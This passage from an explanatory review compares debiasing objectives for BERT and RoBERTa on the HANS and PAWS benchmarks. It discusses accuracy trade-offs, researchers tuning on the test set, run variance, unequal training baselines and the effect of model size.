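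He and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing every MNLI pair that their overlap model classified correctly, which left only pairs where overlap pointed to the wrong label. By the same conversion from F1 scores, BERT then rejected about 98% of invalid subsequences but accepted only about 2% of valid ones. Its MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%. DRiFt avoided this extreme by gradually reducing the influence of the pairs that the overlap model classified correctly, instead of removing them.

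The same trade-off appears in paraphrase detection. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on QQP and tested it on PAWS. Ordinary BERT classified 96.9% of the paraphrases and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases correctly. Product of experts changed these figures to 71.0% and 49.9%, and lowered accuracy on QQP's duplicate questions from 88.4% to 80.8%. Confidence regularisation reduced accuracy on paraphrases less, to 91.0%, but classified only 19.8% of the non-paraphrases correctly. It raised $D$ from 7 to 11 points, compared with 21 for product of experts.

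Utama and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the data. Their bias model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of QQP pairs, compared with 12% of MNLI pairs. Most of the softened targets in QQP therefore gave the two labels nearly equal probability, which gave the main model little to learn from. Confidence regularisation worked best when the training data contained enough counterexamples. After 2,500 PAWS pairs were added, it reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, while ordinary BERT reached 71.6%.

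### Tuning on the test, chance and model size

Some of these methods had an unfair advantage, because their designers already knew what HANS tests. Clark and colleagues used test results to choose the penalty strength in Learned-Mixin +H, which they call an important caveat. Reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation have no such setting, and the first two scored higher on HANS. But the bias models for HANS used features chosen to match its heuristics, so success on HANS does not show that a model would avoid a shortcut nobody had anticipated.

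He et al. also tried DRiFt on the stress test that adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. When DRiFt used overlap features, BERT's F1 score on entailed pairs fell from 19.2% to 15.0%, although a model that relied less on overlap should have done better. They also suspect that the odd wording affects models in other ways.

Chance is a less serious objection to the averaged results. Utama and colleagues trained each model five times, with a standard deviation on HANS of 1.1 points for ordinary BERT and 2.6 for product of experts. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

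$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1^2+2.6^2}{5}}\approx1.3\text{ points},$$

so a gain of 8.1 points is unlikely to be luck. The difference of 0.1 points between product of experts and confidence regularisation is meaningless by the same standard. Clark and colleagues averaged eight runs, but they too noticed large differences between runs and suspected that the more complex methods made them worse.

The choice of baseline matters more. According to *Generalization in NLI*, published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. The paper's own training program produced 69%, which equals the best scores from changed objectives in the table. A comparison is informative only if both models are otherwise trained the same way, but He et al. trained ordinary BERT for four epochs and DRiFt for eight, because DRiFt learned more slowly. Longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores by itself, so it may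 account for some of DRiFt's 17-point gain.

Larger models can match the benefit without a special objective. RoBERTa-large scored 80 to 82% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, well above any BERT-base model trained with a changed objective. RoBERTa's advantage is less certain on subsequences, where BERT-base scored 65 to 67% with product of experts or confidence regularisation, and RoBERTa-base scored 64% after ordinary fine-tuning by Tu and colleagues. The studies used different training programs, but on subsequences, the hardest heuristic for both models, changing the objective seems to have helped at least as much as using a better pretrained model.

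### Work since 2025

Researchers still use product of experts, as the title of *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) indicates. Of the other 2026 methods described earlier, Ravuru and Srivastava's still gave unstable HANS scores, and Sun and Troitskii did not test theirs on HANS.

The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B accepted more than half of the invalid HANS hypotheses, so it would be a natural model for testing the older objectives. Their scores on BERT-base can't show how well they would work on Llama, because a larger model may already make better use of the few counterexamples in MNLI.
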